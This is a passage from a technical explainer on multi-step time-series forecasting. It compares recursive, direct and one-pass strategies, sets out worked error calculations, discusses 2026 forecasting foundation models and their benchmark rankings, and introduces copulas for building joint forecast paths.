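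A second test used Pangu-Weather, another weather model, reimplemented and trained from scratch. SOFT cut its temperature error by 5%, from 29.4 to 27.9 degrees, which was still too large for the forecasts to be useful.

SOFT trains the model on the errors of a frozen copy, but the deployed model makes different errors. In the earlier worked example, the true coefficient is 0.9 and the model uses 0.95. The frozen copy's first step is too high, so fine-tuning compensates by lowering the coefficient to 0.81/0.95 = 0.853. But the deployed model uses 0.853 for the first step too. Over two steps it multiplies the starting value by 0.73 instead of 0.81, an error almost as large as before in the opposite direction. A second round of SOFT would bring the coefficient back to 0.95. If each round also includes an equal number of original training pairs, as in Data as Demonstrator, the coefficient goes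 from 0.95 to 0.878, 0.910 and 0.896, and settles at 0.9. A large network can adapt more flexibly than a single coefficient, especially since its own forecasts are easy to tell from real states.

### Correcting the forecast afterwards

Nguyen and colleagues leave the forecasting model unchanged and train a second, much smaller network to predict its errors. The method works as follows:

1. Roll out the finished model on validation data that it wasn't trained on, and record the error of each block.
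2. Split each forecast block into a trend, which is a moving average over 25 steps, and a seasonal remainder.
3. Train the small network to predict the error in each part from the forecast and the values before it.
4. For a new forecast, complete the whole rollout first, then add a fraction of the predicted corrections.

The corrections never go back into the forecasting model, so later blocks still start from uncorrected forecasts and its errors keep snowballing. The second network can remove only the part of these errors that follows a predictable pattern.

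Compared with uncorrected rollouts, the method reduced mean squared error by an average of 2.3% on seven common benchmark datasets and 10.1% on three others (births, river flow and sunspots). Some of this gain is unrelated to feedback. With the model TimeXer on ETTm1, a dataset of electricity transformer readings taken every 15 minutes, the correction reduced the error by 2.8% over 96 steps, which the model forecasts in one pass without reusing its own predictions. Over 720 steps the reduction was 6.9%, so the correction may also compensate for feedback errors, although an ordinary bias can grow with the horizon too.

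The second network also adds capacity and learns from extra data. To test whether the extra data explained the gain, Nguyen and colleagues retrained the forecasting models on the traffic dataset with the validation data included, and the correction still helped.

The correction tests did not include one-pass models, but the paper's other figures allow a comparison. For TimeMixer on traffic data, the mean squared error was 0.504 in one pass, 0.549 in a rollout and 0.543 after correction, so correction closed only about an eighth of the gap between the rollout and the one-pass forecast. On ETTh1, the rollout was already more accurate than the one-pass forecast, and correction improved it further.

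### Shortening the chain of feedback

SutraNets, a method by Bergsma and colleagues, changes the order in which the model generates values. It splits a series into K interleaved sub-series and gives each its own recurrent network. With hourly data and K = 6, one sub-series contains hours 1, 7, 13 and so on, and the next contains hours 2, 8, 14 and so on. One version generates a whole sub-series, then the next conditional on it, until all six are complete.

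For a 168-hour forecast, the first sub-series reaches the end of the week in 28 draws instead of 168, and the later sub-series fill in the hours between. The total number of draws stays the same. Each draw still depends on earlier ones, and the chain rule holds for any order of the values, so the result is a proper sample path.

Bergsma and colleagues tested SutraNets on cloud computing demand, electricity, traffic, Wikipedia page views and two sets of images treated as sequences. The best versions reduced the error of the median forecast by about 15% on average compared with C2FAR, a standard step-by-step network. The average reduction was 9% to 10%, according to the published figures, compared with the best alternative on each dataset, which was sometimes a simple seasonal forecast.

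One version helps to show where the gain comes from. It uses six networks but generates the hours in their normal order, so it has as much feedback as C2FAR. Each network handles only every sixth value, which makes it easier to carry information over long periods. The table gives the total absolute error as a percentage of the total of the true values:

| Method | Cloud demand | Electricity | Traffic |
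|---|---|---|---|
| C2FAR | 3.2 | 10.6 | 19.3 |
| Six networks, normal order | 3.3 | 9.9 | 15.5 |
| Six networks, one sub-series at a time from the last | 2.3 | 9.3 | 15.7 |

On cloud demand, the whole improvement came from the new order, which supports the idea that feedback was the problem. On traffic, the new order added nothing. Capacity mattered there too, since a larger C2FAR with four layers reached 14.4. SutraNets has about K times as many parameters as a single network of the same size but takes about as long to run. The tests did not include a neural one-pass baseline.

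### What training cannot remove

None of these methods can supply information that isn't in the context. Training a model on its own forecasts can teach it how much to rely on them, but not which random changes will occur.

Training also can't change how sensitive the real system is to its starting point. It can only reduce the extra sensitivity that comes from the model's own mistakes. The starting value always contains some measurement error, so if the real system amplifies errors, a long forecast will be wrong however well the model has learned the system's rule.

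A model can still lower its average error by responding less strongly to its input than the real system does. Its forecasts stay closer to the long-run average, which can be the right choice for a single best guess. But the model would then produce similar futures from slightly different starting points that in reality would lead to very different ones, and its sample paths would understate the risk of extreme outcomes.

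## Does a separate forecast for each horizon do better?

A forecaster can avoid feedback by fitting a separate model for each horizon. The coffee shop would train one model to forecast sales one day ahead, another for two days ahead, and so on up to seven, using only observed sales as inputs. Statisticians call this the direct strategy and a rollout of a one-step model the recursive strategy. In this comparison, the rollout feeds back point forecasts.

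Direct forecasts contain no snowballing error, but they are often less accurate than recursive ones. If the one-step model is right, the recursive strategy makes better use of limited data. Direct forecasts tend to be more accurate when the one-step model leaves out something that matters at longer horizons and there is enough data to estimate each horizon separately.

Chevillon (2005), in *Direct multi-step estimation and forecasting*, traces the idea of making a separate forecast for each horizon to a 1961 paper by Cox, who showed that if the average level of a series can shift, the best model parameters depend on the horizon.

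### When the one-step model is right

For the earlier series with a coefficient of 0.9 and noise of variance 1, the best 10-step forecast is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 times the last value, so both strategies have to estimate this multiplier from the forecaster's n observations.

The recursive strategy estimates the one-step coefficient a by least squares, which has a variance of about (1 − a²)/n = 0.19/n, and raises the estimate to the tenth power. A small error δ in a changes a¹⁰ by about 10a⁹δ, or 3.87δ. The variance of the 10-step coefficient is therefore

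$$(10a^9)^2\,\frac{1-a^2}{n}\approx 15.0\times\frac{0.19}{n}\approx\frac{2.9}{n}.$$

The direct strategy regresses the value 10 steps ahead, $x_{t+10}$, on $x_t$. The regression error $u_t$ is a weighted sum of the ten random shocks from $t+1$ to $t+10$, so consecutive errors share nine of their ten shocks. Because of this overlap, $n$ observations contain much less information than $n$ independent ones would.

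To calculate the effect, note that the estimated coefficient misses the true one by $\sum x_tu_t/\sum x_t^2$. For two starting points k steps apart, the covariance of the x values is $a^k/(1-a^2)$ and the covariance of the errors is $a^k(1-a^{2(10-k)})/(1-a^2)$. Multiplying these and dividing by the squared variance of x gives $a^{2k}-a^{20}$. Adding this up over all pairs gives a variance of

$$\frac1n\Bigl[(1-a^{20})+2\sum_{k=1}^{9}(a^{2k}-a^{20})\Bigr]\approx\frac{0.88+5.06}{n}\approx\frac{5.9}{n}.$$

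Without the overlap, only the 0.88 would remain. The same formulas give the variance at other horizons:

| Steps ahead | True coefficient | Recursive variance × n | Direct variance × n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1.4 | 8.8 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 9.5 |

The recursive strategy's advantage grows with the horizon. At 50 steps, it raises its estimated coefficient to the 50th power, which correctly gives almost zero for any estimate near 0.9. The direct regression has to estimate the 50-step coefficient from noisy data, and will often fit a spurious relationship instead.

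The effect on the forecast itself is much smaller, because most of the error is unavoidable noise. With 100 observations, the noise contributes 4.62 to the mean squared error at step 10. Estimation error adds about 0.15 with the recursive strategy and 0.31 with the direct one, so the direct forecast's total error is only about 3% higher.

### When the one-step model is wrong

Now suppose the true series depends on its last two values,

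$$x_t=0.5\,x_{t-1}+0.4\,x_{t-2}+\text{noise},$$

but the forecaster uses a model with only one lag. With plenty of data, the best one-lag coefficient at any horizon equals the correlation between values that far apart. The one-step correlation is 0.5/(1 − 0.4) = 0.833. Each later correlation is 0.5 times the one before plus 0.4 times the one before that, which gives 0.817, 0.742, 0.698 and 0.645 for steps 2 to 5.

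The recursive strategy learns the coefficient 0.833 and uses 0.833⁵ ≈ 0.40 for the 5-step forecast. The direct strategy learns the best coefficient for that forecast, about 0.65. The recursive forecast returns to the usual level too quickly, and its mean squared error is 10% higher than the direct forecast's. More data can't close this gap, because the one-step estimate converges to a value that is wrong for 5-step forecasting.

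But the forecaster could also add the missing lag. A recursive forecast from the correct two-lag model has a 5-step error of 2.22, compared with 2.27 for the direct one-lag forecast and 2.50 for the recursive one-lag forecast. The omission is easy to find here because it raises even the one-step error by 19%.

The direct strategy's advantage also depends on the horizon. It is still 10% at step 10, but falls to 4% at step 20 and below 0.1% at step 50, where the last value barely helps predict the outcome. This fits Chevillon's conclusion that in stationary series, whose statistical behaviour stays the same over time, the gains from direct forecasting fade as the horizon grows. These gains can last longer in series whose level shifts or drifts.

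Chevillon and Hendry (2004), in *Non-Parametric Direct Multi-step Estimation for Forecasting Economic Processes*, go further and conclude that direct forecasting improves accuracy in finite samples only when the model is wrong and the series is non-stationary. That can't be true of every model, because the two-lag series is stationary and the direct one-lag forecast must still be more accurate than the recursive one once the sample is large enough. The direct forecast's estimation error shrinks toward zero as the sample grows, while the recursive forecast's bias remains. In a short sample, the estimation error can easily cancel the gain.

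### A test on 170 economic series

Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006) made the largest classic comparison, in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods for forecasting macroeconomic time series*. They used 170 monthly US series from 1959 to 2002, including output, employment, interest rates and prices, and forecast 3, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. For most series the forecasts began in 1979. At each date they re-estimated the models using only the data up to that point.

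All the models were linear. Some used the last 4 months, some used the last 12, and others used a number of lags chosen by a statistical criterion. The table shows the direct forecast's mean squared error divided by the recursive forecast's, averaged over series. A value above 1 means the recursive forecast was more accurate.

| Series and number of lags | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
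|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 170 series, 4 lags | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| All 170 series, 12 lags | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| 35 price, wage and money series, 4 lags | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 35 price, wage and money series, 12 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Other 135 series, 4 lags | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.09 |

The differences were small at short horizons, but the recursive strategy was more accurate at 24 months, as in the worked example with the correct model. In the worst tenth of series at that horizon, the direct forecast's error was at least 20% higher than the recursive forecast's, however the number of lags was chosen. Marcellino and colleagues also found that direct forecasts did slightly better relative to recursive ones in the second half of the test period. The models had more data by then, which supports estimation error as the explanation.

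Prices, wages and money were the exception. With 4 lags, direct forecasts reduced the 12-month error by 13%. But recursive forecasts with 12 lags reduced it by 20% from the same baseline, and direct forecasts with 12 lags reduced it only slightly more, by 21%. As in the two-lag example, most of the recursive strategy's disadvantage came from using too few lags.

Overall, the most reliable choice was a recursive model whose number of lags was selected by the Akaike information criterion, a score that weighs fit against the number of parameters. Its average error was the lowest, or tied for lowest, at every horizon. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann reach a similar conclusion from theory and simulations in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*. They find that recursive forecasts do better in small samples and at long horizons, while direct forecasts may do better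 when the model's dynamics are wrong.

### Why nonlinear models are different

Both worked examples and all the economic forecasts above use linear models. Such models are the basis for a common rule of thumb that recursive forecasts have high bias and low variance, while direct forecasts have low bias and high variance. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the forecasts over many possible training sets. Variance is how much the forecast changes from one training set to another.

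With a nonlinear model, recursive forecasts can be biased even when the model fits perfectly. Suppose the shop is equally likely to sell 10 or 30 bags tomorrow, and average sales for the following day are x²/40, where x is tomorrow's sales. That average is 2.5 after 10 bags and 22.5 after 30, so the correct two-day-ahead forecast is 12.5. The recursive strategy puts tomorrow's mean, 20 bags, into the formula and gets 10.

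Ben Taieb and Atiya (2016), in *A Bias and Variance Analysis for Multi-Step-Ahead Time Series Forecasting*, derive the size of this gap for small noise. If f is the true one-step rule and the noise has variance σ², the recursive two-step forecast is biased by about ½σ²f″, even with unlimited data. The gap disappears in a linear model, where f″ is zero. It also disappears if the forecaster uses sample paths, drawing random values for tomorrow, running the model on each and averaging the results. The bias therefore comes from feeding a point forecast back into the model.

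Ben Taieb and Atiya then measured bias and variance in simulations, where they knew the correct forecast. They used three processes, two nonlinear and one linear, and series of 50, 100 or 400 values. For each combination of process and length, they generated 2,000 training series and fitted small neural networks and nearest-neighbour models. The nearest-neighbour models forecast by averaging what followed similar stretches of the past.

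The recursive strategy generally had the highest variance, contrary to the rule of thumb, and its bias was sometimes the highest and sometimes the lowest. It did well with neural networks on two of the processes, one linear and the other a small neural network. In both cases, the model could represent the true one-step rule. Direct forecasts improved as the series got longer, and with 400 values they generally had the lowest bias.

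Direct forecasts do worse on short series partly because the last few values can't be used as training inputs until their outcomes are known. With 50 values and two lags, a one-step model has 48 training examples and a 10-step model has 39. Fitting each horizon separately can also produce implausible jumps between one day's forecast and the next. Ben Taieb and Atiya got the most consistent results when they also trained each horizon's model on the horizons just before and after it.

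### Splitting the error into three parts

The paper by Green and colleagues on epistemic error, from November 2025, explains why the rule of thumb fails. It splits the expected squared error of a forecast into

$$\text{noise}+\text{structural gap}+\text{estimation variance}.$$

Noise is the error of the best possible forecast. The structural gap is the extra error that the chosen type of model makes even with its best parameters. Estimation variance is the further error from estimating those parameters from limited data.

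For linear models, Green and colleagues argue that the two strategies have the same structural gap. Their proof covers a model with two lags that forecasts two steps ahead. If the one-step coefficients are b₁ and b₂, applying the model twice gives the two-step coefficients

$$\alpha_1=b_1^2+b_2,\qquad \alpha_2=b_1b_2.$$

For any α₁ and α₂, substituting one equation into the other gives b₁³ − α₁b₁ + α₂ = 0. A cubic equation with real coefficients always has a real solution, so for each two-step linear forecast with coefficients α₁ and α₂, there is a one-step model that reproduces it. The result doesn't extend to every linear model. With a single lag, iterating the one-step model gives a two-step coefficient of b², so it can't reproduce a two-step forecast whose coefficient is negative.

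The proof also shows only that a suitable one-step model exists, and one-step training may not find it. In the earlier example with a missing lag, a one-step coefficient of 0.916 would give the best 5-step coefficient (0.916⁵ ≈ 0.645), but training on one-step errors gives 0.833. The structural gap is the same for both strategies, yet the recursive forecast is 10% worse. Under the paper's definitions, this extra error counts as estimation variance, although more data doesn't remove it.

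Nonlinear models can differ in the structural gap itself. Green and colleagues use a one-step model that includes the product of the last two values, y and z:

$$b_1y+b_2z+b_3yz.$$

Suppose a one-step model has terms in y, z and yz, where y is the latest value and z is the one before it. Applying the model twice gives a two-step forecast with terms in y, z, yz, y² and y²z. A direct two-step model of the same form has only the first three terms, so the recursive forecast can follow curves that the direct one can't. But the recursive forecast's five coefficients depend on just three parameters, so they can't vary independently. Which strategy has the lower bias depends on the series.

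Repeating a one-step model can also increase or reduce its estimation variance. In the example with a coefficient of 0.9, the variance is multiplied by 15 at step 10. With a coefficient of 0.5, it is multiplied by 0.0004, because the tenth power of anything near 0.5 is close to zero.

The paper's simple variance formula for direct forecasts assumes independent errors, but errors over overlapping horizons are correlated. In the 0.9 example, the formula would give a coefficient variance of 0.9/n instead of 5.9/n, which would make the direct strategy look better than the recursive one when it is worse.

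Green and colleagues also find that errors in the recorded data favour direct forecasts, while randomness in the process itself favours recursive ones. Suppose counting errors make up 10% of the variance in the shop's recorded sales, and true sales have a one-step coefficient of 0.9. A one-lag model fitted to the records has a coefficient of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and applying it ten times gives a ten-step coefficient of 0.12. In a direct ten-step model, the errors reduce the coefficient by 10% only once, which gives 0.9 × 0.9^10 = 0.31. Here too, a longer context would help the recursive model, because it could average out the counting errors.

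Green and colleagues' test on real data used the ETTm1 electricity transformer readings and neural networks with only two hidden units. Across 50 repetitions, the recursive model had lower error on average but varied more from run to run. **So recursion can have lower bias and higher variance, the reverse of the usual rule.** However, the test covers only two steps, and they trained the recursive network on its two-step rollout, a multi-step loss, so the result doesn't show that ordinary one-step training would do as well.

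### Hybrids and *Stratify*

Several strategies combine recursive and direct forecasting. DirRec fits a separate model for each horizon but gives each one the earlier forecasts as extra inputs. Rectify makes a recursive forecast and then trains a direct model for each horizon to predict its error, much like the correction method of Nguyen and colleagues. The recursive and direct strategies can also each forecast a block of consecutive steps at once, with the direct strategy fitting one model per block. If one block covers every horizon, both strategies become a single model with one output per horizon.

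In *Stratify*, Green, Stevens and colleagues (2024) put all of these strategies into one framework. A base strategy makes the forecast, a second strategy predicts its error, and the forecaster chooses the type and block length of each. They tested it on 18 datasets with horizons of 10, 20, 40 and 80 steps, five kinds of model and three random starting points, for a total of 1,080 experiments. They tested the full set of combinations only with the simplest neural network. For a transformer at horizon 80, the strategies that need a separate model for each step would have required training 86,400 networks.

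No strategy was best everywhere, and the differences between existing strategies weren't statistically significant. In more than 84% of experiments, at least one new combination beat every existing strategy. That figure overstates the advantage of the new combinations, because it compares the lowest error among many new strategies with the lowest among fewer old ones. If ten old and ninety new strategies were all equally good, a new one would still have the lowest error 90% of the time.

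Some of the networks were also poorly trained. On electricity data, the best new strategy for the recurrent network had a mean squared error of about 1.54 million at every horizon, worse than the 0.985 million from always predicting the average. Random forests, which average many decision trees, had an error of 13,500 at horizon 10. The new combinations reduced the recurrent networks' error by 28% on average but the random forests' by only 5%. The 5% is probably closer to what a forecaster with a well-trained model could gain.

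For the other four kinds of model, the best recursive combination predicted half the horizon at a time and then corrected the whole forecast in one pass, which uses only one round of feedback.

If no strategy is always best, a forecaster could choose one for each forecast. Green, Stevens and colleagues (2024), in *Time-Series Classification for Dynamic Strategies in Multi-Step Forecasting*, trained a classifier to make this choice from the recent values of the series. Their method, DyStrat, beat the best fixed strategy in 94% of cases on ten datasets and reduced the mean squared error by 11% on average. The comparison was demanding because they picked the best fixed strategy using the test data, which a real forecaster couldn't do.

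Kim, Lee and Song gained only 0.2% in MASE when they chose a feedback schedule for each series with Chronos-2. The two results aren't directly comparable, but DyStrat may have gained more because it chooses among small networks trained separately for each strategy. These networks can make quite different errors, while every schedule for Chronos-2 uses the same pretrained model. Another possible reason is that three of DyStrat's ten datasets are synthetic, including two chaotic systems with no added noise, where recent values may be more useful for predicting which strategy will work than they are in a shop's sales.

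## How do models predict the whole horizon in one pass?

The direct strategy fits a separate model for each step of the horizon. A neural network can make all the forecasts with one set of parameters, because it can have as many outputs as the forecaster needs. For the coffee shop's seven-day horizon, with nine quantiles per day, one forward pass produces 63 numbers, none of which is fed back as input.

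MQ-RNN, a network from 2017, processes the past one value at a time, as DeepAR does, but outputs every quantile of every future step together instead of drawing sample paths. Its training method, forking sequences, makes a complete forecast from every point in the series instead of only from the end. With a year of daily sales and a seven-day horizon, one pass over the record gives 358 training forecasts, each with a full week of true sales to compare it with. Meyer and colleagues note that these forecasts overlap, which averages away some of their volatility.

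A network with 63 fixed outputs can't forecast an eighth day. This limit matters little to a company that trains a model for its own weekly orders, but the developers of a foundation model don't know in advance how far ahead its users will need to forecast.

### The pinball loss

Developers train these models to output quantiles by minimising the pinball loss. If q is the forecast for the quantile at level τ, and y is the value that occurs, the loss is

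$$\rho_\tau(y-q)=\max\{\tau(y-q),\,(\tau-1)(y-q)\}.$$

For the 0.9 quantile, every bag sold above the forecast costs 0.9, and every bag by which sales fall short of it costs 0.1. Suppose the forecast is 30 bags and there is an 80% chance of selling 30 or fewer. Raising the forecast to 31 adds 0.1 to the loss in those cases and saves 0.9 in the other 20%. The expected loss therefore changes by

$$0.8\times0.1-0.2\times0.9=-0.10.$$

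Raising the forecast reduces the expected loss until there is a 90% chance that sales won't exceed it. At that point, forecasting one more bag would add as much expected loss (0.9 × 0.1) as it would remove (0.1 × 0.9), so the 0.9 quantile minimises the expected loss. At τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error, and the best forecast is the median.

Training averages this loss over all quantile levels and all steps of the horizon. Averaging twice the pinball loss over many evenly spaced levels approximates CRPS, so these models train on nearly the same quantity the benchmarks measure.

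### Longer output patches

A model can handle different horizons by keeping the rollout but making each output patch longer. With TimesFM's early 128-step output patches, a 512-step forecast requires feeding predictions back 3 times, compared with 15 times for 32-step patches.

This shortens the feedback chain but doesn't remove it. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes a new version of Google's model, released on 31 August 2026, that predicts the whole horizon in one pass.

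### Filling in blank patches

TimesFM-3 and most other leading models treat the future as missing data. To forecast 96 steps in patches of 32, the model takes the context followed by three blank patches and outputs quantiles for all three in one pass. A 320-step forecast uses ten blank patches. The same parameters can therefore be used for many horizons.

The blank positions can share internal information. In a causal transformer, for example, the model fills the third blank using the context and its internal representations of the first two blanks, but it doesn't treat forecasts for those two as observed inputs.

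Models learn to fill in blanks through contiguous patch masking, which the foundation model TiRex introduced in 2025. *HART* (2026), a report on another foundation model, gives the following procedure:

1. Choose a group length and a masking probability at random, each up to a fixed maximum.
2. Divide the training series into groups of that many consecutive patches.
3. Hide each group with the chosen probability, replacing its values with blanks.
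4. Forecast the series, and use the true values of both hidden and visible patches to calculate the loss.

Two neighbouring groups can both be hidden, which creates a longer gap and trains the model to forecast further ahead. Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Timestral* that r hidden patches in a row after a visible patch train the model to forecast up to r + 1 patches ahead. If every hidden patch stood alone, the model would never be trained to forecast more than two patches ahead.

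TiRex-2, Toto-2, TimesFM-3 and t0 all use this method. TiRex-2 processes the series with a recurrent network called xLSTM, while the other three are transformers. TimesFM-3 predicts nine quantiles per step. Meyer and colleagues report that TimesFM-3's output patches are longer than the spacing between them, so it blends the forecasts where the patches overlap.

Chronos-2 uses blanks only at the end of the series. Its developers split each training example into a context and a future window, and calculate the loss only on the window. *Tafsut* (Si Salem, Doroch and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar layout for a foundation model from Huawei. Each of the model's blank patches contains the times of its 16 steps, zeros for the values, and markers showing that nothing was observed.

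In both models, every context position can use information from later positions as well as earlier ones. This makes training less efficient, because each forward pass covers only one starting point and one horizon. If the model also forecast from the middle of the same series, its representation of the early values would already contain information from the later values it was supposed to predict. A causal model uses only current and earlier values at each position, so it can forecast from every patch boundary in one pass, much as MQ-RNN does with forking sequences.

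Masking has a different drawback. Once training hides a patch, later forecasts from the same series can't use it as context, so more training on long horizons leaves less context. Timestral, from the French company Mistral, avoids this by giving each patch two positions during training. One holds the true values and serves as context for later forecasts, and the other is blank and produces the forecast for that patch. The blank positions can use the earlier context, but the context positions never use the blank ones. This roughly doubles the number of positions to process in training.

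Even with this design, the model trains less on long horizons than on short ones. A block of four blank patches gives one forecast at each distance from one to four patches, while a block of one gives only a one-patch forecast. If blocks of one, two, three and four patches are equally common, the model makes four times as many forecasts one patch ahead as four patches ahead.

Timestral's output scaling also keeps a small amount of feedback. The model converts each patch back to the original units using the mean and standard deviation of all values through the previous patch, with predicted medians in place of future values. If the context has 2,048 steps and the medians for the first 32-step patch are all 10 bags too high, the mean used for the second patch is 0.15 bags too high. The t0 model avoids this feedback by using only observed values to set the scale.

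### Where the leading models stand

Meyer and colleagues published the scores below on 22 September 2026. The fev-bench skill score is the percentage by which a model's quantile loss is below the seasonal naive forecast's, so higher is better. On GIFT-Eval, lower scores are better.

| Model | GIFT-Eval CRPS | GIFT-Eval MASE | fev-bench skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.4557 | 0.6668 | 48.7 |
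| Granite-PatchTST-FM | 0.4672 | 0.6846 | not listed |
| t0-beta | 0.4738 | 0.6865 | 46.7 |
| Toto-2, largest version | 0.4759 | 0.6956 | 44.4 |
| TiRex-2 | 0.4781 | 0.6973 | 45.5 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.4854 | 0.6978 | 47.3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 0.4903 | 0.7050 | 42.2 |
| Toto-1 | 0.5173 | 0.7501 | 40.8 |

Sources from autumn 2026 name different leaders on fev-bench, mainly because new models kept appearing. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a September report on a model for tabular data, also ranks TimesFM-3 first, as does *PathFM*, whose rankings stop at 26 September. Mistral then released Timestral on 15 October, according to *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of carbon-intensity forecasts. Petralia and colleagues report that the largest Timestral model (209 million parameters) came first on both measures on both benchmarks, and that the 123-million-parameter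 version came second.

A third candidate, TimeRSI, is a coding agent that writes and tests extra code around TimesFM-3 for each task, such as a rule that forecasts zero demand on certain holidays if at least 80% of a customer's past values on those holidays were zero. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *TimeRSI* that it has a fev-bench skill of 51.2, compared with 49.0 for TimesFM-3 alone, but they don't compare it with Timestral. Because TimeRSI isn't a single model, Timestral has the strongest claim to first place among single models as of October.

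Many models compete just below the top. In November, Si Salem and colleagues ranked Tafsut fourth on GIFT-Eval by point accuracy and fifth by probabilistic accuracy, but eighth on both fev-bench measures. These rankings include only models with public parameters that forecast without training on the task.

Good marginal forecasts don't seem to require sampling. On 12 GIFT-Eval tasks, Meyer and colleagues found that the 80% intervals of t0-alpha, the smaller t0 model, contained 79.8% of outcomes, and TiRex's contained 79.4%. Those of Toto-1, which draws sample paths, contained 78.3%, and Chronos-2's contained 74.4%. One-pass forecasts are also quick. The largest Timestral model forecasts 96 steps from a context of 2,048 in 0.11 seconds on eight threads of an ordinary server processor.

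### What the rankings cannot show

TimesFM-3 predicts the whole horizon in one pass, whereas TimesFM-2.5 forecast patch by patch. The newer model's CRPS on GIFT-Eval is 7% lower, but Google also increased the number of parameters from 231 million to about 330 million and trained the model to use several related series together. We therefore can't tell from these scores how much of the improvement came from removing feedback. Measuring that requires running the same model both ways, as in the earlier tests of t0 and Chronos-2.

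Model size alone explains little of the difference in accuracy. The 22-million-parameter version of Toto-2 has about a seventh as many parameters as Toto-1, but its CRPS is 4% lower. Timestral's 28-million-parameter model beats the largest Toto-2, which is about 90 times its size. The other possible explanations are training data, training method and network design, which developers usually change all at once.

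Part of the fev-bench score reflects how well a model uses additional information, such as planned promotions or weather. On 30 tasks where such information was available for the forecast period, adding it raised t0-alpha's skill from 36.7 to 43.0, more than the gap between TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2. GIFT-Eval, where most tasks involve a single series, is therefore more relevant to a shop that has only its own sales history.

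The scores also depend on the choice of tasks. *fev-bench* (2025) supports confidence intervals based on resampling the results, and *PathFM* gives 95% intervals of 44.4 to 53.6 for TimesFM-3 and 42.7 to 51.9 for Chronos-2. The difference is more certain than the overlap suggests, because both models forecast the same tasks and tend to do poorly on the same ones. Still, an average lead of two points is weak evidence of which model will better forecast one shop's sales.

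Some evidence suggests that the fev-bench ranking carries over to new data. For the t0 report, Macrocosm, a company that models the US power grid, tested several models on hourly electricity prices in Texas. TimesFM-3 had the best CRPS, followed by Chronos-2 and t0-beta, the same order as on fev-bench. Lower in the ranking, t0-alpha beat TiRex-2, which is ahead of it on fev-bench.

Results by horizon are also hard to interpret. Among 17 models on GIFT-Eval, t0-alpha ranked 12th on short-term tasks and 6th on long-term ones. Meyer and colleagues suggest that its one-pass forecasts are more stable than its competitors' over long horizons. But many of those competitors also forecast in one pass, so one-pass forecasting can't be the whole explanation.

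### Beyond the trained horizon

A user can append any number of blanks, but the model was trained only up to a certain length. Timestral's longest training block is 1,024 steps, twice the longest gap in t0-alpha's training. That covers 2.8 years of daily sales, far more than the coffee shop needs, but only 17 hours of readings from a sensor that takes one every minute.

Past the limit, a forecaster can stretch the mask or return to rolling out large blocks, as Timestral does by feeding back medians. The two methods worked about equally well in the earlier t0 test, but they may not for other models or longer horizons.

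Blanks can also cover a gap before the first step the forecaster needs. For example, a clothing buyer who orders winter stock in spring needs a forecast that starts six to nine months after the latest sales figures. Meyer and colleagues note that t0 can skip up to 992 steps this way and still forecast one patch of 32.

### When the future could go several ways

Suppose a café buys 20 bags from the shop every other day, so total sales alternate between 10 and 30 bags a day. After a holiday, the café is equally likely to start again on Monday or Tuesday. Each day's sales are then equally likely to be 10 or 30 bags, so the 0.1 quantile is 10 every day and the 0.9 quantile is 30. Both traces are flat, although sales in either possible future change by 20 bags from one day to the next.

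The median is no better. Any forecast between 10 and 30 has the same expected absolute error, 10 bags, so the expected pinball loss is also the same for all of them. The model might forecast 20 bags every day, which the shop never sells. If the café had a 60% chance of starting on Monday, the median would follow the Monday-start pattern exactly, but the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles would stay flat.

These quantiles are correct for each day separately, but they leave out the dependence between days. To recover the alternation, the forecaster has to add that dependence or use a model that generates whole paths.

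Using only a few quantiles adds another error. Suppose a model gives nine quantiles for one of these days, with a median of 20. Joining them with straight lines puts 20% of the probability between 10 and 30 bags, where no outcome can fall. With quantiles every 0.05, this drops to 10%. According to *PathFM*, a small set of quantiles approximates a distribution with several peaks poorly and can pull forecasts towards the mean.

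*PathFM* also shows forecasts flattening on the Lorenz system, a set of equations whose solution circles one of two centres and switches between them irregularly. The forecast from a version of Chronos-2 trained on such systems lost most of its movement within 256 steps, while the true system kept circling. The forecast was part of a 4,096-step rollout, so feeding back smoothed forecasts may have contributed to the flattening.

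## Can realistic paths be built from one-pass forecasts?

A one-pass model can forecast each day's sales well and still leave the coffee shop unable to work out how much to order for the week. Suppose the forecast for each of the next seven days is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 bags. The variance of the weekly total is

$$10^2\sum_{i=1}^{7}\sum_{j=1}^{7}r_{ij},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between days i and j. The daily forecasts don't determine these correlations, and the total depends heavily on them:

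| How the days depend on each other | Standard deviation of the total | Extra stock for a 90% chance of lasting the week |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 26 | 34 |
| Correlation of 0.8 to the power of the gap in days | 56 | 72 |
| All days move together | 70 | 90 |

The daily forecasts are the same in all three rows. If the middle row is true but the shop assumes independence, it holds 34 extra bags and has a 27% chance of running out instead of 10%.

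A shop that samples each day independently will order too little for the week but overestimate its busiest day. The busiest day's 0.9 quantile is 22 bags above the daily average if the days are independent, but only 13 if they all move together, because seven independent days give seven separate chances of a peak.

A rollout supplies the missing dependence, but it takes on the order of N × H forward passes and exposes the forecast to snowballing error. The alternative is to keep the one-pass forecasts and add the dependence separately.

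### Sklar's theorem

Sklar's theorem (1959) shows that any joint distribution can be separated into its marginal distributions and a copula, which describes how the steps depend on each other.

A copula works with quantile levels instead of sales. If Friday has a 90% chance of 30 bags or fewer, then selling 30 bags on Friday corresponds to a level of 0.9. Taken alone, each day's level is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whether the day is usually busy or quiet. The copula, C, is the joint distribution of these levels:

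$$P(X_1\le x_1,\dots,X_H\le x_H)=C\bigl(F_1(x_1),\dots,F_H(x_H)\bigr),$$

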